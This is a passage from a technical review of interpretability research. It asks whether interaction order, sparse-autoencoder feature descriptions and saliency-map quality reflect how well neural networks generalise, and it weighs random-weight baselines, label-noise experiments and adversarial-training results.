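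For example, suppose interaction A has an average effect of 2 in training and 1 in testing, while interaction B has −1 in training and 0.5 in testing. Listing the positive effects first and then the sizes of the negative ones gives (2, 0, 0, 1) for training and (1, 0.5, 0, 0) for testing. The smaller values at each position add up to 1 and the larger ones to 3.5, so the similarity is 1/3.5, or about 0.29. B adds nothing to the overlap because its sign changed.

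Zhou and colleagues tested networks trained on census records, television news data and handwritten digits. Low-order interactions were usually more similar between training and test data than high-order ones. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues later found that similarity also declined with order in three image classifiers and a small language model (*Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, 2025).

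This may partly reflect how hard high-order interactions are to measure. An interaction of order m combines 2^m outputs with alternating signs, so errors build up. If every output contained independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise would be 0.14 in an order-1 interaction and 0.8 in an order-6 interaction. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, noise in the input makes the variance of an interaction grow roughly exponentially with its order. They take this as the reason high-order interactions generalise poorly. But noisy averages would also differ between two random halves of the training set, where overfitting can't be the cause, so comparing two such halves would show how much of the decline is noise.

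### The effect of wrong labels

Zhou and colleagues trained three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-11) on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% wrong labels. They measured the average strength of the interactions of each order on training images. Networks trained with more wrong labels usually had stronger high-order interactions.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the interactions at each stage of training with those of the finished network. The order-1 interactions usually approached their final values sooner when fewer labels were wrong. They present both results as curves and don't state the size of the differences.

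There is good reason to expect the first result, because a network needs something peculiar to a photo to fit its wrong label, and a combination of many details is more likely to be unique than any single detail. Still, one bright patch, which would be an order-1 interaction, could be enough. And some rules that carry over to new data, such as checking that a circle has no gaps, need many features at once.

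The experiment has two weaknesses. Like Fel and Vigouroux, Zhou and colleagues treat the share of wrong labels as a measure of how badly a network generalises, rather than comparing the interactions with test accuracy. They also divide the interaction strengths by the average change in output between a fully masked and an unmasked picture. If wrong labels make a network less confident, this divisor shrinks and interactions of every order look stronger. *Towards the Three-Phase Dynamics of Generalization Power of a DNN* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the label-noise evidence as lacking rigour. Quanshi Zhang worked on both papers.

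Another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments shows that high-order interactions are harder to learn. They trained a small network to output 1 only if a chosen set of its ten binary inputs were all 1. If the set was small, the network usually learned the rule directly. If the set was large, it first learned low-order interactions that it later had to remove. But the training data contained all 1,024 possible inputs, so the experiment could not test the network on new ones.

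A more direct test is to change the interactions and see what happens to generalisation. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* by adding terms to the training loss that encourage or suppress interactions of chosen orders. Networks steered towards low orders generalised better but fitted their training data less well, and steering them towards high orders had the opposite effect. This supports the link between interaction order and generalisation, although almost any constraint that makes memorisation harder might narrow the gap between training and test performance.

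Deng and colleagues also define order differently from Zhou and colleagues. They measure how two features interact when m other features are visible, and call m the order. Their high-order interactions therefore include simple Harsanyi interactions between the two features. By their measure, networks have strong low-order and high-order interactions and weak middle-order ones, while Zhou and colleagues found most of the sizeable Harsanyi interactions in the middle orders. Both findings can be true, but evidence about one kind of order doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

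### Decay and spindle shapes

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, propose that generalisable and non-generalisable interactions are distributed differently across orders. Generalisable interactions are strongest at order 1 and weaken as the order rises, which they call a decay shape. Non-generalisable interactions are strongest in the middle orders, a spindle shape, and their positive and negative effects largely cancel out.

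To check this, they trained image classifiers and a small language model until the gap between training and test loss began to widen. Up to that point the interactions were mostly decay-shaped, and those that appeared afterwards formed a spindle. They also added random noise to the weights of trained classifiers and, separately, made small changes to the input pictures to mislead the network. In both cases the new interactions formed a spindle, which grew with the amount of noise. Finally, they fitted a mixture of the two shapes to each network. More noise increased the spindle part and left the decay part nearly unchanged.

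The spindle may be weak evidence about memorisation, because its shape follows from how many sets of each size exist. Ten features form 10 sets of one, 45 of two, 120 of three, 210 of four and 252 of five, and then the numbers fall. If a disturbance changes all interactions by similar random amounts, the total change at each order will rise and fall with the number of sets of that size. Cheng and colleagues derive their spindle formula from this reasoning. The weight-noise experiment therefore mainly confirms that random changes to the weights change interactions randomly. It also suggests one reason why MeGe fell when Fel and Vigouroux corrupted weights, since each network would gain different random interactions on top of the ones it shared with the others.

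The interactions that appear late in ordinary training are better evidence, because nobody adds noise in that setting. But Cheng and colleagues caution that the decay and spindle shapes describe only a general trend, so individual interactions in the decay part may fail on new data and individual ones in the spindle part may generalise.

### Two or three phases of training

*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) had earlier described the same process in two phases, based on seven networks and six data sets of images, text and 3D shapes. Before training, random weights produce a spindle-shaped distribution of interactions across orders. In the first phase, the network loses its middle- and high-order interactions and learns low-order ones. In the second, it learns interactions of steadily higher order, and the gap between training and test loss soon starts to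 widen. Test accuracy keeps rising, however, so some of what the network learns in this phase must be useful.

He and colleagues split the second phase in two. At first, the network learns both simple and complex interactions, and test loss still falls, though more slowly than training loss. Later, it learns almost only high-order interactions, which rarely generalise to unseen data. Training loss continues to fall while test loss stays level or rises.

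To judge individual interactions, He and colleagues trained a second network on the test set. They count an interaction as generalisable if it is also sizeable in the second network and has the same sign there. MeGe similarly compares a network that trained on an example with one that didn't. In most of their image and language models, He and colleagues found that high-order interactions generalised less well than low-order ones. They list a language model with 8 billion weights but also write that they haven't evaluated any above 1 billion, so it isn't clear how large these models were.

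Zhang, Ren and Lou reported a similar test in August 2026. They trained one VGG-16 on each half of the TinyImageNet training set. More than 70% of the total effect of order-1 interactions in the first network recurred in the second, compared with 32.75% at order 6. Positive effects recurred more often than negative ones (42.7% against 31.6%). Recurrence clearly fell as order rose, but about a third of the effect at order 6 still recurred, so a high order alone doesn't identify memorisation.

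An interaction can also be missing from the second network for reasons unrelated to generalisation. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that high-order interactions appear on only some examples, and that these examples usually differ between two equally accurate networks. When the networks shared only their first-layer weights, the interactions appeared on similar examples in both, even if the networks had trained on different pictures. Part of this may come from the method, because the picture features the experimenters masked were outputs of the early layers. But if starting weights matter this much, one comparison network isn't enough. He and colleagues tried several, and say it is still unclear how to classify an interaction that recurs in only one of them.

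They also subtracted the non-generalisable interactions from each network's output. Training loss rose and test loss hardly changed, so the gap between them shrank. He and colleagues conclude that these interactions directly cause overfitting. But the comparison isn't fair, because they chose which interactions to keep using the second network, which had learned the correct answers for the test pictures and had never seen the training pictures. Subtracting interactions on this basis should raise training loss more than test loss, whatever the cause of the gap. Choosing them with a network trained on a third set of pictures would be fairer.

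### Masking and the choice of features

Every interaction depends on what replaces the masked features. Suppose a network multiplies its two inputs, which are 2 and 3. If masking sets an input to 0, the output is 0 whenever either input is masked, so the order-2 interaction is 6 and the others are 0. If masking sets an input to 1, the outputs are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The order-1 interactions are then 1 and 2, and the order-2 interaction is only 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, so the same network appears much less complex on the same input.

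Zhang's group has used replacements including average values, a special mask token for text and fixed values inside an early layer. Masked pictures also look unlike anything in the training set. A network trained on wrong labels might respond more erratically to them, which would strengthen its high-order interactions even if those interactions had nothing to do with the stored examples.

How well a network's interactions seem to generalise also depends on how the researchers calculate them. To separate AND from OR interactions, they choose the split that makes the interactions as sparse as possible. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) reports that the AND interactions found this way are sparser and generalise better than the original Harsanyi interactions.

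Only a small number of features is practical, because calculating all the interactions among n features takes 2^n masked inputs, or 1,024 for ten features and about 34 million for 25. Zhang, Ren and Lou call 25 intractable and merge neighbouring image regions to get down to 13. Scoring single pixels is infeasible, so the researchers typically choose about ten patches of a picture. The order of an interaction then depends on how they divide the picture. A ball can produce an interaction of order 1 if it fits into one patch, or of order 6 if it is spread over six.

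These problems would matter less if other groups had obtained the same results with their own methods. Quanshi Zhang co-authored all the papers reporting the interaction experiments described here, and no independent replication or detailed critique seems to exist as of December 2026.

### Where in the network memorisation happens

In *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019) used linear probes to compare networks trained on correct labels, networks trained on partly or wholly random labels, and networks with random weights. A linear probe is a simple linear model trained to predict a property of the input, such as its colour, from the activity in one layer. If the probe succeeds, that layer contains the property in an easily readable form.

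They trained Inception v3 on photographs of textures and probed one of its early layers. The table gives the mean squared error of four probes on 376 pictures that they hadn't used to fit the probes.

| Property | Random weights | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of cyan | 200,000 | 0.032 | 0.070 |
| Amount of orange | 700,000 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Texture: energy | 2,000,000 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
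| Texture: correlation | 800,000 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The network that had memorised random labels represented colour and texture about as well as the healthy one, and did better on two of the four properties. The errors for random weights are so large that the probes must have failed. The amount of cyan is a share of the picture's pixels, so always guessing the average would give an error below 1. These errors therefore don't show that the untrained layer contained no information about colour.

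Graziani and colleagues trained networks with six hidden layers on MNIST with between 0% and 100% of the labels corrupted, then probed each layer for the area of the digit. Corruption didn't affect the probe's accuracy in the first layer, but reduced it increasingly in deeper layers. They suggest that memorising networks extract simple properties in their early layers and use the deeper ones to match those properties to arbitrary labels.

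If so, a method that mainly reflects the early layers, as Guided Backprop seems to, could produce normal-looking maps for a network that has memorised its labels. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, so it should be more likely to reveal the damage. That fits Fel and colleagues' finding that Grad-CAM was among the methods most sensitive to damage, although they didn't compare layers.

Graziani and colleagues also trained Inception v3 with half of the labels corrupted and tracked the two halves separately. The network learned the correct labels sooner than the corrupted ones, and they saw similar results on CIFAR-10. This independently supports the part of the phase account that says networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. The experiment doesn't test whether the exceptions involve more features at once.

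## Language models with random weights

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and researchers often explain it by describing its internal activity instead of scoring its inputs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) adapted the 2018 weight test to such descriptions. They found that models with random weights, which can't predict text, often get descriptions that score as well as those of trained models. The 2026 version of their paper is titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*; transformers are the standard architecture for language models.

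### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token in a text. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small model in which a single unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible reason is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, meaning its own combination of the numbers. This works if only a few concepts are active at once.

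A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions. From an activation x it computes

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D h + b_D.

The first step gives the strength of each feature, with negative values set to zero. (These features are directions inside the model, unlike the input features of earlier sections.) The second step rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard training loss:

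loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is λ times the sum of the strengths, which discourages using many features at once. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the SAE has features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly from the first two features, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with strength 5. The penalties are 7λ and 5λ, so training favours the single feature.

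Heap and colleagues used an SAE variant that keeps the 32 strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. Their SAEs had 64 features for every number in the activation, or 32,768 for the smallest model.

### Writing and scoring descriptions

There are too many features to describe by hand, so researchers use another language model to describe them. This model reads passages in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "the colour black". A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages.

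Heap and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as both writer and judge, and gave the judge two kinds of task. In detection, the judge decides whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Fuzzing therefore tests whether the description identifies the right words as well as the right kind of text.

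The score is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of true examples the judge accepts against the share of false ones it accepts, at every cut-off. The area equals the probability that a random true example gets a higher rating than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the judge rates the true examples 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and the false ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the true example has the higher rating in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the area is 0.89.

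### Trained and random models compared

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models from 2023, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (weights). They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model at step 0, with its original random weights
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
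- the same, but with the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output
- a control, with trained weights but a new random input vector each time a token occurs

They trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of text and sampled 100 features from each. The trained and random models had similar fuzzing scores across model sizes, while the control scored far lower. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. In the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, scores fell from the early layers to the late ones. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no overall decline, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model the trained version scored worse in the later layers.

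Heap and colleagues plot the averages as curves, but they also report the values for two randomly chosen features per layer in each version of the largest model. The table averages these values. The "random" columns combine all three kinds of random weights, so each of their entries covers six features, while the other entries cover two.

| Layer | Score, trained | Score, random | Score, control | Token entropy, trained | Token entropy, random |
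|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 24 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| 28 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

Single rows are unreliable with so few features. Over all layers, the average score is 0.85 for the trained model, between 0.84 and 0.87 for the three random ones, and 0.49 for the control. In the last two layers, the random models score higher than the trained one, at 0.91 against 0.71. If the score followed generalisation, the trained model would score higher.

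Reconstruction accuracy didn't separate the models well either, since the SAEs reconstructed the activations of random models about as accurately as those of trained ones. Another common measure is how much worse a model predicts text when its activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstruction. It isn't useful for this comparison, because a random model predicts badly with or without the SAE.

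The description score also doesn't always fall when the SAE itself is damaged. Heap and colleagues gave some SAEs for the 1-billion model only twice as many features as there are numbers in the activation, with 4 active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much less well, but their features got similar description scores. But when they cut the SAE's training data from 1 billion tokens to 1 million, the score was slightly lower in the earliest layers and fell sharply with depth.

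### Features tied to a single token

Token entropy, in the last two columns of the table, helps explain the similar scores. It measures how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens and is 0 if only one token activates the feature. It rises with depth in the trained model but stays low at all depths in the random models.

For example, one feature in layer 28 of a random model responds only to the ampersand, and the judge gets a perfect score of 1 using a description that mentions this. Another, in layer 24, responds only to "vegetables" and scores 0.96. By contrast, a feature in layer 20 of the trained model is active on parts of surnames, such as those of Lena Dunham and Angelina Jolie, and has an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. Heap and colleagues found that in random models, features that respond to more tokens generally have worse descriptions. Only the trained model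 had features with both high entropy and high scores.

Entropy is informative only alongside the description score, since high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. The control has the highest average entropy in the printed sample, 0.54, because its features respond to unrelated tokens.

One feature in a random model was described as "polite expressions of gratitude" and scored 0.95, but the passages printed with it show that it responds to the fragment "cou", as in "couple". The judge may have relied on the repetition of that fragment among the marked tokens. If so, fuzzing can give a repetitive feature a high score even when its description is wrong.

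However, most of the descriptions of single-token features are probably accurate. A feature in a useless network can really respond to the ampersand, just as a heat map can faithfully show a bad rule. The description score is closer to a measure of fidelity than of what the model has learned, so a high score for a random model doesn't prove that the score is broken. But a high average isn't evidence that the SAE has found interesting computations. Heap and colleagues limit their conclusion similarly, and don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

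### Where the structure comes from

Heap and colleagues propose two reasons why SAEs find describable features in random networks. Text may already have a sparse structure that random weights preserve, or random networks may add such structure themselves.

The first is easy to show for a single layer without a nonlinear step. Suppose an activation is x = Dz + noise, where z is a long list of concept strengths, mostly zero, and the columns of D are the concepts' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

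Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

The random layer changes the directions but not z, which is still sparse. We can therefore use an SAE to look for the same concepts after the layer as before it.

To test the second, they created artificial data from 512 concepts in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed it through a small random network. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise. Before passing through the network, the artificial data took much less SAE activity to represent than the noise did. Afterwards, the difference was small, which suggests that the random network produced fairly sparse output whatever its input. Word vectors and Pythia's token embeddings also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random network.

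The paper leaves open which cause matters more. The control suggests that sparsity alone isn't enough, because its features were impossible to describe even though its inputs passed through a full trained network. It lacked a fixed vector for each token. The fully randomised models had such vectors and scored well, even though the vectors were random and contained no learned information about meaning. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the SAEs for its largest version had over 260,000 features, enough for five per token. A fixed vector for each token may therefore explain many of the high scores without any deeper structure in the text.

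### Measures that do detect training

Bricken and colleagues had tried random weights in 2023 and reached a more favourable conclusion. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in a one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the result. The SAE learned many single-token features, for tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature". It also learned features that they couldn't interpret sensibly, which responded to arbitrary-looking parts of familiar contexts such as computer code. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the tokens alone provide.

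The two sets of results are compatible. Both teams found single-token features in random models, but Bricken and colleagues read the features and noticed what was missing. An average score doesn't show this, because an ampersand feature counts as a complete success.

Bricken and colleagues also argue that a feature's effect on the model's output is better evidence about the model than the text that activates the feature. The SAE is trained without information about the later part of the model, so if a feature that responds to DNA sequences also makes the model predict DNA, the SAE can't have created that match. They asked a language model to predict from each feature's description which tokens the feature would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for SAE features and 58% for single units, compared with 50% for guessing. A random model should fail this test, because its weights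 haven't been trained to connect a feature to suitable next words.

Board games allow a stricter check. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used models trained on records of chess and Othello games. The rules of each game supply a list of features that a good SAE should find, such as "there is a knight on F3". Heap and colleagues report that this approach did separate trained chess models from random ones. This makes sense because a model has to compute a knight's position from many earlier moves, and no single token contains that information.

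### Random baselines in later work

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. One version fixed the features' directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder, which determines what activates each feature. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

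On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the soft-frozen SAE nearly matched a fully trained one. Its description score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. With another type of SAE, the soft-frozen version reproduced 79% of the variance in the activations and the fully trained version 85%. The soft-frozen SAE also did at least as well on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there.

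"Soft-frozen" is far from random, though. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in any new direction that training favours. Two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 allows a lot of learning. In the stricter versions, with completely fixed directions or a fixed encoder, the share of variance fell to about 60%, and only about 30% of the features with a fixed encoder had description scores above 0.7. These versions still did better than one might expect from partly random SAEs, but they didn't match the trained ones on everything.

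Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, where some features were much rarer than others, four types of SAE reproduced 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

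Another check, similar to MeGe, is to compare SAEs trained from different random starts. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* does this for a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the SAEs' directions were no more alike than random ones. Agreement kept rising for over 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random baseline. That baseline must have been about 0.30, so an agreement of 0.30 between two SAEs would have been no better than random.

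Guessing is still a common baseline. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a description score of 0.866 for the units of a new architecture that allows only a few to be active at once. An ordinary model with the same prediction loss scored 0.605, and guessing would score 0.5. The comparison with the ordinary model is useful, but an untrained version of the new architecture would show how much of the advantage comes from training rather than sparsity.

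Similar problems affect circuits, which are small sets of connections inside a model that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by measuring how closely it alone reproduces the full model's answers. *Query Circuits* (2025) found that randomly built circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on this kind of test for two sets of exam questions, MMLU and ARC Challenge. A score of 0.2 on those questions is therefore not evidence of a real circuit.

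*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size from the same discovery method and finds that the one with the higher fidelity score sometimes performs worse on new prompts. In one group of pairs, choosing the circuit with higher fidelity lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. This comparison addresses generalisation more directly than the random baselines do, because it is between working circuits of different quality.

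### Why random weights can't show degrees of generalisation

Like a random image classifier, a random language model has memorised nothing and has no generalisation gap. Comparing it with a trained model tests whether a score depends on learning at all, but not whether the score would fall if a model generalised slightly less well, or whether it distinguishes memorisation from a rule that also works on new data. A score could pass this test by detecting any effect of training, including memorisation. Failing is more informative, because if a score is the same for a trained model and a random one, a high value can't be evidence of good generalisation.

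A graded test would need models between these extremes. The Pythia suite includes copies of each model from many points in training, so researchers could compare description scores and token entropy with the model's loss on new text at each point. Training models on reduced or partly corrupted text would be closer to Fel and Vigouroux's design.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin ran a similar test on the SAEs themselves. He checked whether the measures in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, could distinguish different stages of an SAE's training, and whether they gave stable results when rerun on the same SAE with a new random seed. Two measures did so badly across his checks that he advises against using them, and the others were also noisy. A graded experiment on language models would therefore need repeated runs to distinguish a small decline in the score from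 noise.

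## Does explanation quality follow accuracy in undamaged networks?

Undamaged networks also differ in accuracy, because of architecture, training or chance. If explanations track generalisation, the more accurate of these networks should have better explanations. Studies disagree on whether this is so, partly because they define a good explanation in different ways.

### Seven networks at the University of Waikato

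The clearest claim of a link comes from *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, in which Jia, Frank and colleagues trained seven image classifiers on two data sets. CUB-200-2011 has 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, with a box drawn around each bird. The other set has 534 photographs, and the task is to detect kahikatea, a conifer native to New Zealand. Experts marked the pixels that belong to the trees.

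Jia and colleagues scored each heat map by the area under the ROC curve, which measures how often a pixel inside the marked area gets a higher attribution than one outside it (0.5 is chance). The table shows the Pearson correlation between the networks' test accuracy and their average map score. The middle column repeats the calculation without AlexNet, using the scores printed in the paper.

| Explanation method | Birds | Birds, without AlexNet | Kahikatea |
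|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.74 |
| Saliency | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| GradientShap | 0.52 | −0.52 | 0.67 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

GradientShap is related to integrated gradients and uses random baselines. Jia and colleagues call the last method BackPropagation but cite the paper that introduced Guided Backprop.

They describe the correlation as strong. But with only seven networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and only one of the eight correlations does. The bird result also depends on AlexNet, which classified 49.5% of the test pictures correctly and had the worst maps with every method. The other six networks show no sign of a positive link. For example, VGG-11 was more accurate than ResNet-18, but its saliency maps scored lower (0.52 against 0.68).

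The kahikatea result is more robust. Without DenseNet, the most accurate network, the correlations are still between 0.42 and 0.76. But the differences in accuracy are small, since the worst network classified 100 of the 108 test pictures correctly and the best 106. The maps were also poor, with a top score of 0.63.

Jia and colleagues then followed each network through 50 epochs of training. Accuracy and map quality were positively correlated in all 56 combinations of network, method and data set, with coefficients from 0.21 to 0.97. This comparison has the advantage of keeping the architecture fixed, but any two quantities that tend to rise during training will be correlated, even if they are otherwise unrelated. The evidence would be more convincing if map quality rose in the same epochs as accuracy and stalled when accuracy stalled.

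They also tried using map quality to choose which epoch's network to keep when only about 53 validation pictures were available. Choosing by a weighted average of accuracy and map quality improved test accuracy for six of the seven architectures, but by less than one percentage point. These gains are for the weightings that did best on the test set, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

### Planted patterns in artificial DNA

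With artificial data, researchers decide what determines the label, so they can score maps without human annotators. Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, used various regularisation techniques, which are meant to discourage overfitting, to train networks on artificial DNA sequences. They then scored the networks' saliency maps against the known answer. Better generalisation didn't imply better maps, but there was no clear trade-off between the two, and well-tuned conventional techniques could achieve both.

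In 2022, Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues from the same laboratory published a larger study, *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*. They trained 390 networks to recognise 200-letter DNA sequences containing at least three motifs, or short patterns, from a core group. They kept the 327 networks whose area under the ROC curve was above 0.97. To score a network's maps, they divided the average attribution at the planted motifs by the average of the ten highest attributions elsewhere. This score didn't correlate with test performance.

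The filter makes that result less surprising. Majdandzic and colleagues report averages for 26 groups of networks, and test performance ranges only from 0.973 to 0.983 across them. A link that is obvious when poor networks are compared with good ones could easily disappear when all the networks are excellent.

The group averages also show how a design choice can hide a link between explanation quality and accuracy. Half of the groups used a ReLU activation in the first layer, and the other half used an exponential activation. The correlations below are calculated from the published averages.

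| First-layer function | Mean test performance | Mean map score | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.978 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Exponential | 0.978 | 2.10 | 0.06 |
| All groups | 0.978 | 1.55 | 0.24 |

The exponential function doubled the map score without changing test performance. Among the ReLU groups, however, those that performed better also had better maps. This is only weak evidence, because each group contains 3 to 15 networks and the groups' performance differs mainly in the third decimal place.

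Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, identified one way maps can be noisy without any loss of accuracy. Networks read each DNA letter as four numbers, a 1 for the letter that is present and a 0 for each of the other three, so the four numbers always add up to 1. If a network added three times this sum to its output and then subtracted 3, its predictions for real sequences would stay the same, but all four gradients would rise by 3. Test accuracy can't reveal this, because the four numbers add up to 1 for every letter in every test sequence.

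The remedy is to subtract the average of the four gradients at each position. If the gradients are 3.5, 2.8, 2.9 and 2.8, the average is 3 and the corrected values are 0.5, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.2. This consistently improved the maps on artificial data. The correction removes only this kind of noise, and other kinds may also leave accuracy unchanged.

### Equally accurate networks with different maps

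Randomness in training alone can change a saliency map considerably. In 2023, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 ResNet-18s on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, for *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the random order of the training images, and all had validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%.

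For each picture, Woerl and colleagues divided the size of the average map by the size of the variation between networks to get a signal-to-noise ratio, s. If the variation is independent between networks, two networks' maps should have a cosine similarity of about s²/(1 + s²). The last column applies this formula to their average ratios.

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Approximate similarity of two maps |
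|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad (on integrated gradients) | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.36 | 0.85 |

SHAP estimates each feature's average contribution over many combinations of features, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the picture. Grad-CAM's lead may be partly artificial, because the method normally sets negative values to zero, so its maps can't cancel out when averaged. Even unrelated maps, with every pixel drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, would have a ratio of 1.73.

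These results show that accuracy doesn't determine a network's map, but they can't show whether maps become more stable as accuracy rises, because the networks were all about equally accurate. Woerl and colleagues checked individual pictures and found no link between prediction quality and the signal-to-noise ratio. In separate tests on Fashion-MNIST, gradient maps were more stable in wider networks and less stable in deeper ones. A comparison between architectures could therefore miss a link with accuracy if the more accurate networks were also deeper.

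Woerl and colleagues suggest that networks partly focus on different features of the same class, so their maps may disagree without being wrong.

### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training trains a network on pictures altered slightly to mislead it. This makes the network harder to fool but usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. If explanation quality followed accuracy, these networks should have worse maps.

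*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 ImageNet classifiers using nine attribution methods. Adversarial training reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76% to 56%. Yet across five architectures, gradient-based maps located the main object significantly better in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. Grad-CAM and methods that hide parts of the picture showed no significant difference. Over all 12 networks, higher accuracy didn't go with better localisation.

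Nourelahi and colleagues also used two measures that don't need annotations. Deletion removes the pixels with the highest attributions first and measures the area under the curve of the network's confidence, so a lower score is better. Insertion adds those pixels to a blank picture, so a higher score is better. Insertion scores rose strongly with accuracy, which suggests a link, but the adversarially trained networks had the best Deletion scores.

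The networks' confidence explains much of this contradiction. The ordinary ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.89 and the adversarially trained one 0.56. If confidence fell linearly to zero as pixels disappeared, the Deletion scores would be about 0.45 and 0.28, so the less confident network would get the better (lower) score even with an identical map. Across networks, the correlation between average confidence and average Deletion score was 0.88. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore advise against using either measure to compare networks that differ in confidence.

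Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training improved some properties of saliency maps and worsened another. The table gives their results for gradient maps before and after adversarial training. Sparseness measures how concentrated the attribution is on a few pixels. Relative output stability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the output, and lower values are better, despite the name.

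| Data set | Accuracy | Sparseness | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% → 79.9% | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% → 80.5% | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 |
| Imagenette | 96.3% → 70.8% | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 |

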